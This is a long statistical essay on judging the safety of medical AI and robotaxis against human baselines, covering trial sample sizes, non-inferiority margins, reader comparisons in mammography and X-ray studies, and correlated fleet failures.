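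Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those found at screening or in the interval afterwards, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. The statistically significant difference in sensitivity (p = 0.031) therefore doesn't prove that AI reduces misses. Sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, with AI and 73.8% without it. If AI had raised detection to 6.4 per 1,000 but left interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement thus comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

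Randomisation should give both arms about the same number of women with cancer, but doctors diagnosed 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 6.76 in the control arm, counting screening and the interval together. Apart from chance, the difference presumably arose because more cancers in the control arm were still undiagnosed when the interval ended. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI arm would have become dangerous later and others never would, so finding them may or may not save lives.

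The pattern among the more dangerous interval cancers is encouraging but weak. The largest difference was in invasive cancers other than the usually slow-growing "luminal A" type. There were 43 with AI and 59 without, a ratio of 0.73 (approximate interval 0.49 to 1.08). Gommers and colleagues rightly present these comparisons as descriptive, because they made several and none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance.

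### How many women a superiority trial would need

Suppose that AI really reduces interval cancers by 20%, from 1.76 to 1.41 per 1,000. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of women needed in each arm, for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first bracket contains the standard cut-offs for 5% significance and 80% power, the second the random variation in the two arms, and the denominator the difference to detect. With p₁ = 0.00176 and p₂ = 0.001408,

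n = 7.85 × 0.003163 / 0.000352² ≈ 200,000

A trial would need about 400,000 women in total, nearly four times as many as MASAI. The expected number of interval cancers would be 353 in the control arm and 282 in the AI arm. The equivalent test for a driverless fleet needed only as many miles as would produce 141 failures by human drivers, but it was one-sided and treated the human rate as known.

| True reduction in interval cancers | Women needed in each arm |
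|---|---|
| 10% | 846,000 |
| 20% | 200,000 |
| 30% | 84,000 |
| 40% | 45,000 |

MASAI had only about a 30% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in interval cancers. For 80% power, the true reduction would have had to be at least 37%, which AI may be unable to achieve. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 37 of them, or 31%. If AI-supported reading caught all 37 and no others, interval cancers would fall by 31%, and a trial of MASAI's size would still fail to detect that reduction more than a third of the time. AI may pick up signs that radiologists cannot see, so the reduction could exceed 31%, but the study suggests that effects large enough for smaller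 trials to detect are unlikely.

Britain's EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) comes close to the required size. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, with enrolment from May 2026 to November 2028. Each of the three arms will have about 220,000 women. The first arm uses standard double reading. In the second, AI in effect replaces the second reader by checking for cancers that a human reader may have missed. In the third, AI sorts mammograms by risk before anyone reads them, much as in MASAI.

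At the Swedish rate of interval cancers, 220,000 women per arm would be enough to detect a 19% reduction. EDITH may be able to detect a somewhat smaller reduction, because it counts interval cancers over three years. If these cancers accumulated steadily, a rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women over two years would become 2.64 over three, and the trial could detect a 16% reduction.

The design loses some of this advantage by randomising clinic days instead of individual women. Everyone screened at a centre on the same day gets the same kind of reading, and women from one clinic day may resemble each other or share the same readers. If a clinic day has m women and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of

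1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 women a day and a correlation of 0.001, the factor would be about 1.05, so 220,000 women would provide as much evidence as 210,000 randomised individually.

EDITH also tests several AI products and assigns one at random to each centre. If the centres were split equally among five products, each product would have 44,000 women per arm, fewer than MASAI had. The trial could then show that AI-supported screening reduces misses on average without showing that any one product does.

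EDITH's main analysis will compare cancer detection and recalls. Missed cancers are not the primary outcome, and the analysis will take place before the data on interval cancers are complete. Women who enrol at the end of 2028 will be followed for three years, until late 2031. Health officials may therefore have to decide whether to adopt AI before they know whether it leads to fewer missed cancers.

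### What happens when radiologists choose

Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use Vara's AI software, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

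The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists chose their viewer partly by how the software had tagged the mammogram. The software tagged 57% of all mammograms as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their worklists before choosing a viewer. Some read the mammograms tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a convenient zoom. As a result, 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

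This difference matters more than its size suggests because over 98% of the detected cancers were in mammograms without the tag. Radiologists had therefore moved many of the likely cancers into the control group. If AI had no effect on detection, this sorting would have made the AI group's detection rate about 13% lower.

The published counts are enough to work out how much the result depends on the adjustment.

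| Comparison | Extra cancers detected with AI |
|---|---|
| No adjustment (6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000) | 8% |
| Adjusted for the normal tag only | 23% |
| Adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists read the mammogram | 17.6% |

The last figure is the published one and the most credible, because radiologists differ in skill and in how often they use AI. Eisemann and colleagues discovered the sorting during the study, changed their analysis plan, and used simulations to find a method to correct for it. They also tested the method with a placebo in place of the AI, where the right answer was zero, and got 0.8%.

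The placebo result is good evidence against a large remaining bias, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it could not exclude a bias of several percentage points. No adjustment can correct for unrecorded reasons, such as a radiologist noticing something odd in an image and switching software. In this study, the bias from sorting was about as large as the 12% difference in interval cancers that MASAI observed. A larger study of the same kind would have less random error but just as much bias.

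PRAIM's published results don't cover interval cancers, which needed two to three more years of follow-up, but they do hint at a possible problem. Among mammograms tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the smaller control group, or 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000. Luck or the choice of readers could explain the gap. But radiologists may also look less carefully at an image tagged normal, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest the tag may make readers less likely to recall a woman. If so, some of the missing cancers will turn up later as interval cancers.

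### How many missed cancers a margin permits

MASAI's 20% margin applies to a rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so it permits up to about 350 extra interval cancers per million women screened. The planners chose the margin by weighing the number of interval cancers against the workload, according to the trial's registration. Double reading a million mammograms takes two million readings, so a 44% reduction saves about 880,000. At the limit of the margin, a programme would accept one extra interval cancer for about every 2,500 readings saved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the radiologists do with the time, and the women whose cancers are missed might judge it differently from the people who run the programme.

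The outcome a margin applies to matters as much as its percentage. PRAIM's 10% margin sounds stricter, but it applied to cancers detected at screening. Ten percent of 5.7 per 1,000 is 0.57, so AI could have found 570 fewer cancers per million women and still passed. Some of those would be found at the next round instead of becoming interval cancers. EDITH sets an absolute margin for recalls of no more than two extra per 1,000 women, which limits unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers. According to ISRCTN, its planners consulted representatives of patients and the public as well as researchers.

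A strict margin requires a very large trial, which makes a lenient one very tempting. The table assumes that AI is exactly as good as double reading and that the trial is designed for 80% power to show non-inferiority.

| Margin | Extra interval cancers permitted per million women | Women needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 176 | 980,000 |
| 20% | 352 | 268,000 |
| 30% | 528 | 130,000 |
| 50% | 880 | 54,000 |

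MASAI had 53,000 women per arm and tested for non-inferiority, meaning that AI was at most 20% worse than double reading. If the two were equally good, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing. It passed because the AI arm had fewer interval cancers, through a real benefit, luck or both. A trial needs more women to show non-inferiority at this margin when AI is really equal than to show superiority when AI really reduces misses by 20%.

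A harmful AI system can pass a trial if the non-inferiority margin is lenient. Suppose that AI increases interval cancers by 10%, and a trial tests it on 200,000 women per arm. The AI would pass 22% of the time with a 20% margin and 99% of the time with a 50% margin. Journalists could then truthfully call it "non-inferior", even though it caused 176 extra interval cancers per million women. The harm can also build up if each trial compares a new system only with its predecessor. If each system has 10% more misses than the one before, the third will have 33% more than the original double reading.

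Mistakes in carrying out a trial often make non-inferiority easier to show. If a fifth of the women in the AI arm actually got ordinary double reading, a 25% increase in missed cancers would appear as a 20% increase. EDITH will have a similar effect on a small scale, because women whose mammograms the software cannot read, for example because of breast implants, will have standard reading but stay in the AI arm for the analysis. Including them is the right way to measure what happens when a screening programme adopts AI, but it makes a real benefit harder to prove and any harm from the AI readings look smaller.

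### Trials with enough deaths to count

Trials can test serious outcomes directly when those outcomes are common. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Software predicted each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors in the intervention group received the software's report, and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The hazard ratio, which resembles a rate ratio but takes account of when people died, was 0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.99.

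In this trial's control group, 4.3% of patients died, a rate 24 times that of interval cancers in MASAI's control group. If its arms were equal in size, this trial would have had about 630 deaths, compared with 175 interval cancers in MASAI, which had more than six times as many participants. A trial needs about 7,900 patients per arm to detect a 20% reduction in deaths, almost exactly what this one had. Detecting the same reduction in interval cancers would take 200,000 per arm.

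Death is also a good outcome to measure because nobody has to interpret an image or decide whether an injury is serious. But the upper limit of 0.99 is barely below 1. One of the secondary results also looks implausibly large. Among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, 0.2% died of heart problems in the intervention group and 2.4% in the control group, a reduction of 93%. About a tenth of patients were high-risk, so this means roughly 2 deaths compared with 19. The interval runs from a 44% to a 99% reduction, so the true benefit could be much smaller. Many of the researchers could also profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

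The trial shows that warnings probably helped doctors save lives, but it does not show that the software misses fewer dangerous cases than doctors do. Both groups had doctors, and the software's misses were patients who died without a warning. If doctors overlooked those patients too, the two groups would do equally badly with them, and comparing the groups would not reveal the software's misses.

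The benefit may also depend on what the software predicts. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, another randomised trial, tested software designed to detect hearts that pump weakly. Deaths were 4.3% with AI and 4.5% without, and the hazard ratio was 1.00 (interval 0.84 to 1.17). The two trials' intervals overlap, so they don't contradict each other, but the second is a reason not to generalise from the first. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, included only one randomised trial whose primary result was a reduction in deaths, the Taiwanese one.

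Even very large trials often measure something more frequent than serious misses. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* summarises a trial with 43,234 patients that tested AI for detecting a severe type of heart attack. The trial's main result was that the typical wait for treatment to reopen the artery fell from 96 minutes to 82.

Researchers can also increase the number of serious events in a trial by recruiting people at high risk. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a protocol from October 2026, describes a plan to introduce AI warnings in stages at several hospitals and count cardiac arrests, especially among high-risk patients. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial of extra MRI scans,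 limited to women whose mammograms looked clear to radiologists but had AI scores in the top 6.9%. The trial's primary outcome combines interval cancers with other advanced cancers, which raises the count further. This design works well for testing MRI but would not work for testing the AI's own misses, because women whose cancers the software scored as low-risk would never enter the trial.

Serious events are too rare in ordinary primary care for most trials to show whether AI changes how often they happen. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinicians in Kenya to work with or without a language-model assistant. Among more than 9,000 patients, 14 died or went to hospital in the AI group and 17 in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio (close to a rate ratio for events this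 rare) was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the assistant could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence of equal safety, and report simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

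## Choosing the clinician to compare with

In a randomised trial such as MASAI, the human baseline is the normal clinical care that the control group receives. Most claims that AI outperforms doctors come from cheaper studies, in which software and doctors assess the same cases and researchers score both against a reference standard. Because both assess every case, these studies need fewer cases than a trial. But the researchers have to choose which doctors to include, how many look at each case and what they may consult, and these choices can determine whether the AI or the doctors score higher.

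### One reader or two

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) analysed 257,671 mammograms from one Danish region. Two radiologists had read each mammogram during normal screening, and a third reading, called arbitration, had settled disagreements. Doctors diagnosed 2,041 cancers at screening or in the two years after it. The first reader alone had flagged 63.7% of them, and double reading with arbitration had flagged 73.9%.

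Suppose that a piece of software would flag 70%.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 63.7% | 1,301 | 740 |
| Hypothetical software | 70% | 1,429 | 612 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 73.9% | 1,509 | 532 |

The software misses 17% fewer cancers than one radiologist but 15% more than double reading, which is what women in Denmark get now. A company could truthfully say that the software beats radiologists, even though it is worse than current Danish care. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the company's comparison would be the relevant one.

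Sensitivity also depends on the cut-off score above which the software recalls a woman. Elhakim and colleagues set the cut-off of a commercial product so that its sensitivity matched the first reader's. At that cut-off, the software recalled 4.0% of women, compared with 2.7% for the first reader.

Even when they missed the same number of cancers, the software and the radiologist who read first missed different ones. The software flagged 139 of the 562 interval cancers and the radiologist flagged 39, but the software flagged 100 fewer of the cancers that screening had found. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, another analysis of the region's data, found a similar pattern.

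The way researchers count cancers can also reverse the result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's software on mammograms from 115,973 British women, counting any cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The software flagged 54.1% of these cancers and the first reader 43.7%. The software also did better than the final decision after double reading and arbitration. But when the count included only cancers found at screening, the software's sensitivity was 91.3%, lower than that of the human process, which had found all of those cancers by definition.

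Both ways of counting cancers bias the comparison. If only cancers found at screening count, the software gets no credit for catching one that the radiologists overlooked. If cancers diagnosed later also count, it gets credit for flagging any woman who later develops cancer, even if it marked the wrong spot. Google's software marked the precise lesion in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged.

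The clinician's seniority also affects the comparison. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated replacing either the first or the second reader in Danish screening with software. Replacing the first reader did not detectably change sensitivity, but replacing the second lowered it by 1.58 percentage points. A likely reason is that the second reader in the region studied is usually a senior radiologist.

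### Microsoft's diagnostic study

In an unusual comparison, Microsoft's AI system solved about 85% of a set of very hard medical cases, while experienced physicians solved 20%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 diagnostic challenges published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A physician or an AI system started with a summary of two or three sentences, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplied the findings, and made up plausible ones when the file had none. Another model scored the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct.

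Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, has a language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. Its most accurate configuration solved 85.5% of the 304 cases. The 21 physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, where they averaged 19.9% and the best reached 41%. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap.

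The choice of physicians and the rules explain some of it. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. None could use a search engine, a language model or any other online medical source, because the answers were published online. In practice, a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would look things up and refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital team.

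Nobody knows how much the usual resources would have helped. Even if they had doubled the physicians' score, it would have been less than half the system's. The study is therefore good evidence that the system solves written cases of this kind better than a generalist working alone, but it does not show that the system would beat the specialists who normally handle such cases.

The study provides even less evidence about dangerous mistakes in ordinary practice. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. They also say they don't know whether its advantage extends to everyday conditions. A system that always looked for a rare disease could do well on these cases and still send many healthy people for unnecessary biopsies in ordinary practice.

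The headline score also counts all wrong answers equally. An answer marked 3 names the right general kind of disease but contains a major error, while following a diagnosis marked 1 would probably lead to harmful care. The system got about 44 of the 304 cases wrong, but the headline score doesn't show how many of those errors were dangerous.

### Studies in working clinics

The most extensive evidence on language models in ordinary consultations comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its assistant, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may ignore, and red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

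*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI assistant. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which made the underlying model. Independent physicians who reviewed records of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The comparison group suited Penda's purposes well because the clinicians without AI worked in the same clinics and used the same records system.

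The errors were too common for most of them to have been catastrophes, though. Korom and colleagues report that the assistant prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits. If that was a 16% reduction, clinicians without the assistant made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits. By the same calculation, they made treatment errors in about 55%. Reducing such common errors doesn't necessarily reduce the rare catastrophic ones. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

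The randomised trial at Penda by Agweyu and colleagues tested nearly the same tool against a harder outcome. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

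The AI group did worse than the control group in the raw figures but better in the adjusted ones, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 24 patients in the control group and 329 in the AI group, while another had 585 and 90. The adjusted figure is more reliable, but it is weak evidence of a benefit, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and is not statistically significant even then. Expert reviewers rated the treatment plans in the AI group as more appropriate, so the evidence that the assistant improved clinicians' records seems stronger than the evidence that it improved patients' health.

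With 9,691 patients, the trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. It would have needed about 39,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths and hospital admissions, and about 290,000 for the same chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Both estimates make the same allowance for patients who share a clinician.

Studies of chatbots that talk directly to patients are much smaller. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's AMIE before an urgent appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical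 and cost-effective.

The clinicians in that comparison received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before seeing the patient, so it doesn't show how AMIE would do against clinicians who hadn't seen its suggestions. The clinicians also had the advantage that they could examine many of the patients in person.

A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety. By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. The rate could be higher among patients the study excluded, including those who needed emergency care or had mental health complaints.

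*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found no study that reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, but the samples were often small. In one study the tool rated 14 of 126 cases as less urgent than they were, and none of those 14 involved life-threatening symptoms. With no life-threatening errors in 126 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 2.4%, a rate that would be alarming in a service with thousands of users a day.

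### When accuracy rises and dangerous errors do too

A triage system can become more accurate while missing more emergencies, just as a fleet could have fewer crashes but more fatal ones. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients who contact a service have an emergency. An old triage system misses 2 of the emergencies and makes 200 mistakes with the other patients, so its accuracy is 79.8%. A new system misses 6 emergencies, three times as many, but makes only 100 mistakes with the other patients, so its accuracy is 89.4%.

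Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, may have found a real example. They gave OpenAI's consumer health tool written cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. Adding test results and vital signs to the cases raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%. But the tool also underestimated the urgency of emergencies more often, in 18 of 32 responses (56%) instead of 15 (47%). A difference of three responses could easily be chance, but accuracy on emergencies clearly did not improve as much as overall accuracy.

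In total, the tool underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. Those 64 responses came from small variations on only two clinical scenarios: an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The tool made no such errors in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. The study found a serious weakness but doesn't show how often real emergencies would trigger it. It also had no human comparison group, so we can't tell whether a nurse on a telephone line would have done better.

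Chest X-rays provide a more direct comparison of dangerous errors. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues studied X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals, 1,231 of which were abnormal. They set the AI software's cut-off so that it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' original reports had. A radiologist graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024).

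| Severity of the miss | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| All misses | 158 | 158 |

A miss counted as critical if it was serious enough that, for example, the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor immediately. The software and the radiologists had the same sensitivity, 87.2%, but the software had nearly twice as many critical misses, a statistically significant difference. Plesner attributes this difference to radiologists taking the patient's clinical situation into account, which the software does not do.

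To have no more critical misses than the radiologists, the software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4%, which means missing about 57 abnormal X-rays instead of 158. Requiring the software only to match the radiologists' sensitivity would therefore have allowed more critical misses than the radiologists made. The stricter setting is practical, because even at 98% sensitivity the software correctly cleared 53% of the unremarkable X-rays.

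A product from the company Oxipit already has European certification to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British law still requires a human to sign off each report. They add that researchers don't agree on what "normal" means, and that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. Software can read the image correctly and still leave such a patient without the advice a radiologist would have given.

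Rates of serious misses from separate studies are hard to compare. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran software silently on 63,083 X-rays at five British hospital sites and found that it made 31 clinically significant misses, or 0.05%. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* found 35 clinically relevant misses by radiologists in 25,104 X-rays they had already reported, or 0.14%. These rates don't show that radiologists miss nearly three times as much, because both studies found misses by looking at disagreements between software and radiologists, so neither could count findings that both had overlooked. The software's rate also depends on which X-rays are counted. It called only 12,422 of them normal, and among those, which are the ones it might report alone, the rate was 0.25%.

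The most dangerous errors in medical advice are often omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 1,100 tasks based on questions that primary care doctors send to specialists. Following the recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, so checking only whether each statement was true would miss most of them.

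*IatroBench* (2026) scored harmful statements and harmful omissions separately for six models. GPT-5.2 had a lower average score than Anthropic's Opus for harmful statements (0.09 compared with 0.16) but a higher one for harmful omissions (1.13 compared with 0.79). Which model looks safer therefore depends on the kind of harm. These scores should be read with some caution because Opus also did the grading, and a model may give better scores to answers like its own.

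Even large differences in the worst errors can be impossible to confirm. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 triage responses from each of three newer chatbots. The share of acceptable answers differed significantly among the three, ranging from 75% for Grok 4.1 to 89% for ChatGPT-5.5. Grok severely underestimated the urgency 8 times and ChatGPT twice, but the differences among the three in those errors were not significant.

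### AI alone or clinicians using AI

Testing software alone shows what it can detect, and testing clinicians without it gives the human baseline. Neither shows what happens when clinicians use the software, because they may ignore its correct warnings or trust it when it is wrong.

Suppose that a clinician misses a share h of serious cases and the software misses a share a, independently of each other. The clinician acts on a share k of the correct warnings about cases that he or she would have missed. When the software wrongly gives reassurance, the clinician drops a share q of the cases that he or she would have caught. Together they miss

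h[1 − k(1 − a)] + (1 − h)aq

If the clinician and the software each miss 10% alone, and the clinician follows every correct warning and ignores all false reassurance, together they miss only 1%. If the clinician follows 30% of the correct warnings and 30% of the false reassurance, they still miss 10%, so the software brings no benefit.

Low values of k are realistic. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's software in a study of 45,602 past mammograms and had 22 readers arbitrate. Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 44 of 136 interval cancers, compared with 21 for two human readers. The arbitrators rejected most of these, leaving 12 with the software and 8 without it, so the software's advantage shrank from 23 cancers to 4.

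The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They had some reason to be sceptical, because the software had not marked the cancer correctly in 36 of the 84 cases where the location was known. A patient's history usually helps doctors, but here earlier mammograms may have persuaded the arbitrators to dismiss some cancers. They had these mammograms for three quarters of the 93 women, and said that the mammograms had changed their decision in about two thirds of those cases.

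Arbitration also removed many false alarms, and the combined process met its target of being no worse than two human readers. The software alone would have found more cancers but recalled more healthy women. A study of the software alone would not have shown either effect of arbitration, and neither would a simulation that assumed how arbitrators respond. Elhakim and colleagues had to make that kind of assumption for cases that never went to arbitration in real life.

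The Penda trial found the same reluctance among clinicians. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's red warnings and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the warnings and partly followed 57.3%. The experts thought the clinicians' decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified in just 28% of cases, a problem that better software alone would not fix.

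The rest of the health system sometimes limits the benefit of an AI system. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a British trial with 93,326 chest X-rays, in which software moved suspicious images to the front of the queue in some sessions and not in others. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that the 558 patients with lung cancer typically waited 44 days for a diagnosis with the software and 46 without it, and the difference was not significant. An investigator quoted in University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* said human readers had also overruled correct findings by the software.

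Deciding whether to deploy AI requires comparing the care patients would get with it to the care they would get without it.

| Proposed use | What to test | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist | The software alone, on the X-rays it would clear | Radiologists' usual reports on the same X-rays |
| Software replaces the second mammogram reader | One reader, the software and real arbitration | Two readers and real arbitration |
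| An assistant advises clinicians | Clinicians with the assistant | Similar clinicians without it |
| A chatbot advises people at home | People using the chatbot | What those people would otherwise do |

The last comparison is the hardest to make, because the alternative to a chatbot might be a doctor, a search engine or waiting to see if the symptoms pass. A chatbot could be worse than a doctor and still prevent deaths among people who would not have seen one. It could also cause deaths by reassuring people who would otherwise have gone to hospital. Scores on written cases cannot show whether a chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes. In research cited by Ramaswamy and colleagues, real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice, so these scores probably make chatbots look safer than they are in use.

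## Correlated failures, new conditions and new versions

Most of the calculations so far rely on the Poisson model, which assumes that failures are independent and that their rate is constant or properly averaged. Human drivers' failures are nearly independent, because millions of people with different habits rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. The robotaxis in a fleet run the same program, so a fault in one car is usually a fault in all of them. Their operator also sends them onto new kinds of road and keeps changing the program. So 271 million miles of past driving can be weaker evidence about next year's driving than the Poisson model implies.

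### When one fault causes many failures

Suppose that a fleet's crashes come in groups of five, because each software fault causes five crashes before the company fixes it. A fleet with μ crashes on average then has μ/5 faults on average. If the faults follow the Poisson model, the variance of their number (the average squared distance from the mean) is also μ/5. Multiplying a count by five multiplies its variance by 25, so the variance of the number of crashes is

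25 × μ/5 = 5μ

instead of the μ that the Poisson model predicts. Statisticians call this *overdispersion*. Fifty crashes now carry only as much information as ten independent ones, and the confidence interval is about √5, or 2.2, times as wide. If the groups vary in size, the variance grows by the average of the squared sizes divided by the average size, so a few large groups can do most of the damage.

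A record without failures also becomes weaker evidence. The fleet avoids crashes only if it has no faults, and the probability of that is e^(−μ/5). That probability falls to 5% when μ is 15, instead of 3. If deaths came in groups of five, RAND's estimate of the miles needed without a death would rise from 275 million to 1.4 billion.

Waymo's robotaxis have had failures in groups like these. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes cars that drove into freeway construction zones. One did so in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more on April 19, after passing signs that the ramps were closed. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. For groups of one, five and seven, the variance is

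(1 + 25 + 49) / 13 ≈ 5.8

times the Poisson value, so the 13 events are worth about two independent ones. These were the events that prompted safety meetings, not a random sample, so the factor of 5.8 is only a rough illustration. But anyone who treated them as 13 separate trials would badly overestimate how precisely they knew the rate.

Most crashes are probably much less clustered than this. In many of Waymo's injury crashes, another driver hits the car from behind, and different drivers presumably do that independently. Even if the variance were five times as large, the interval for Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would widen only from 79%–85% to about 75%–87%. Clustering is a much bigger problem for deaths, because the fleet has had so few.

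The worst case is a shared fault that has not yet caused harm. If a fleet had a 1% chance each year of getting a bad update that killed 100 people before anyone could stop the cars, that would add an average of one death a year. For a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, this is 0.48 deaths per 100 million miles, or two fifths of the human death rate. Yet the fleet would have a 95% chance of going five years without such a disaster. Driving more miles would barely help to test for this risk, because it depends on the number of updates, and a fleet gets few of those however far it drives.

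### Failures that crash counts leave out

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many cars sent requests during the blackout that a backlog built up and cars stood still in the road.

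*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled in the outage and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them manually. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The 1,500 are probably stoppages rather than separate cars, because a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage zone and that some stopped more than once.

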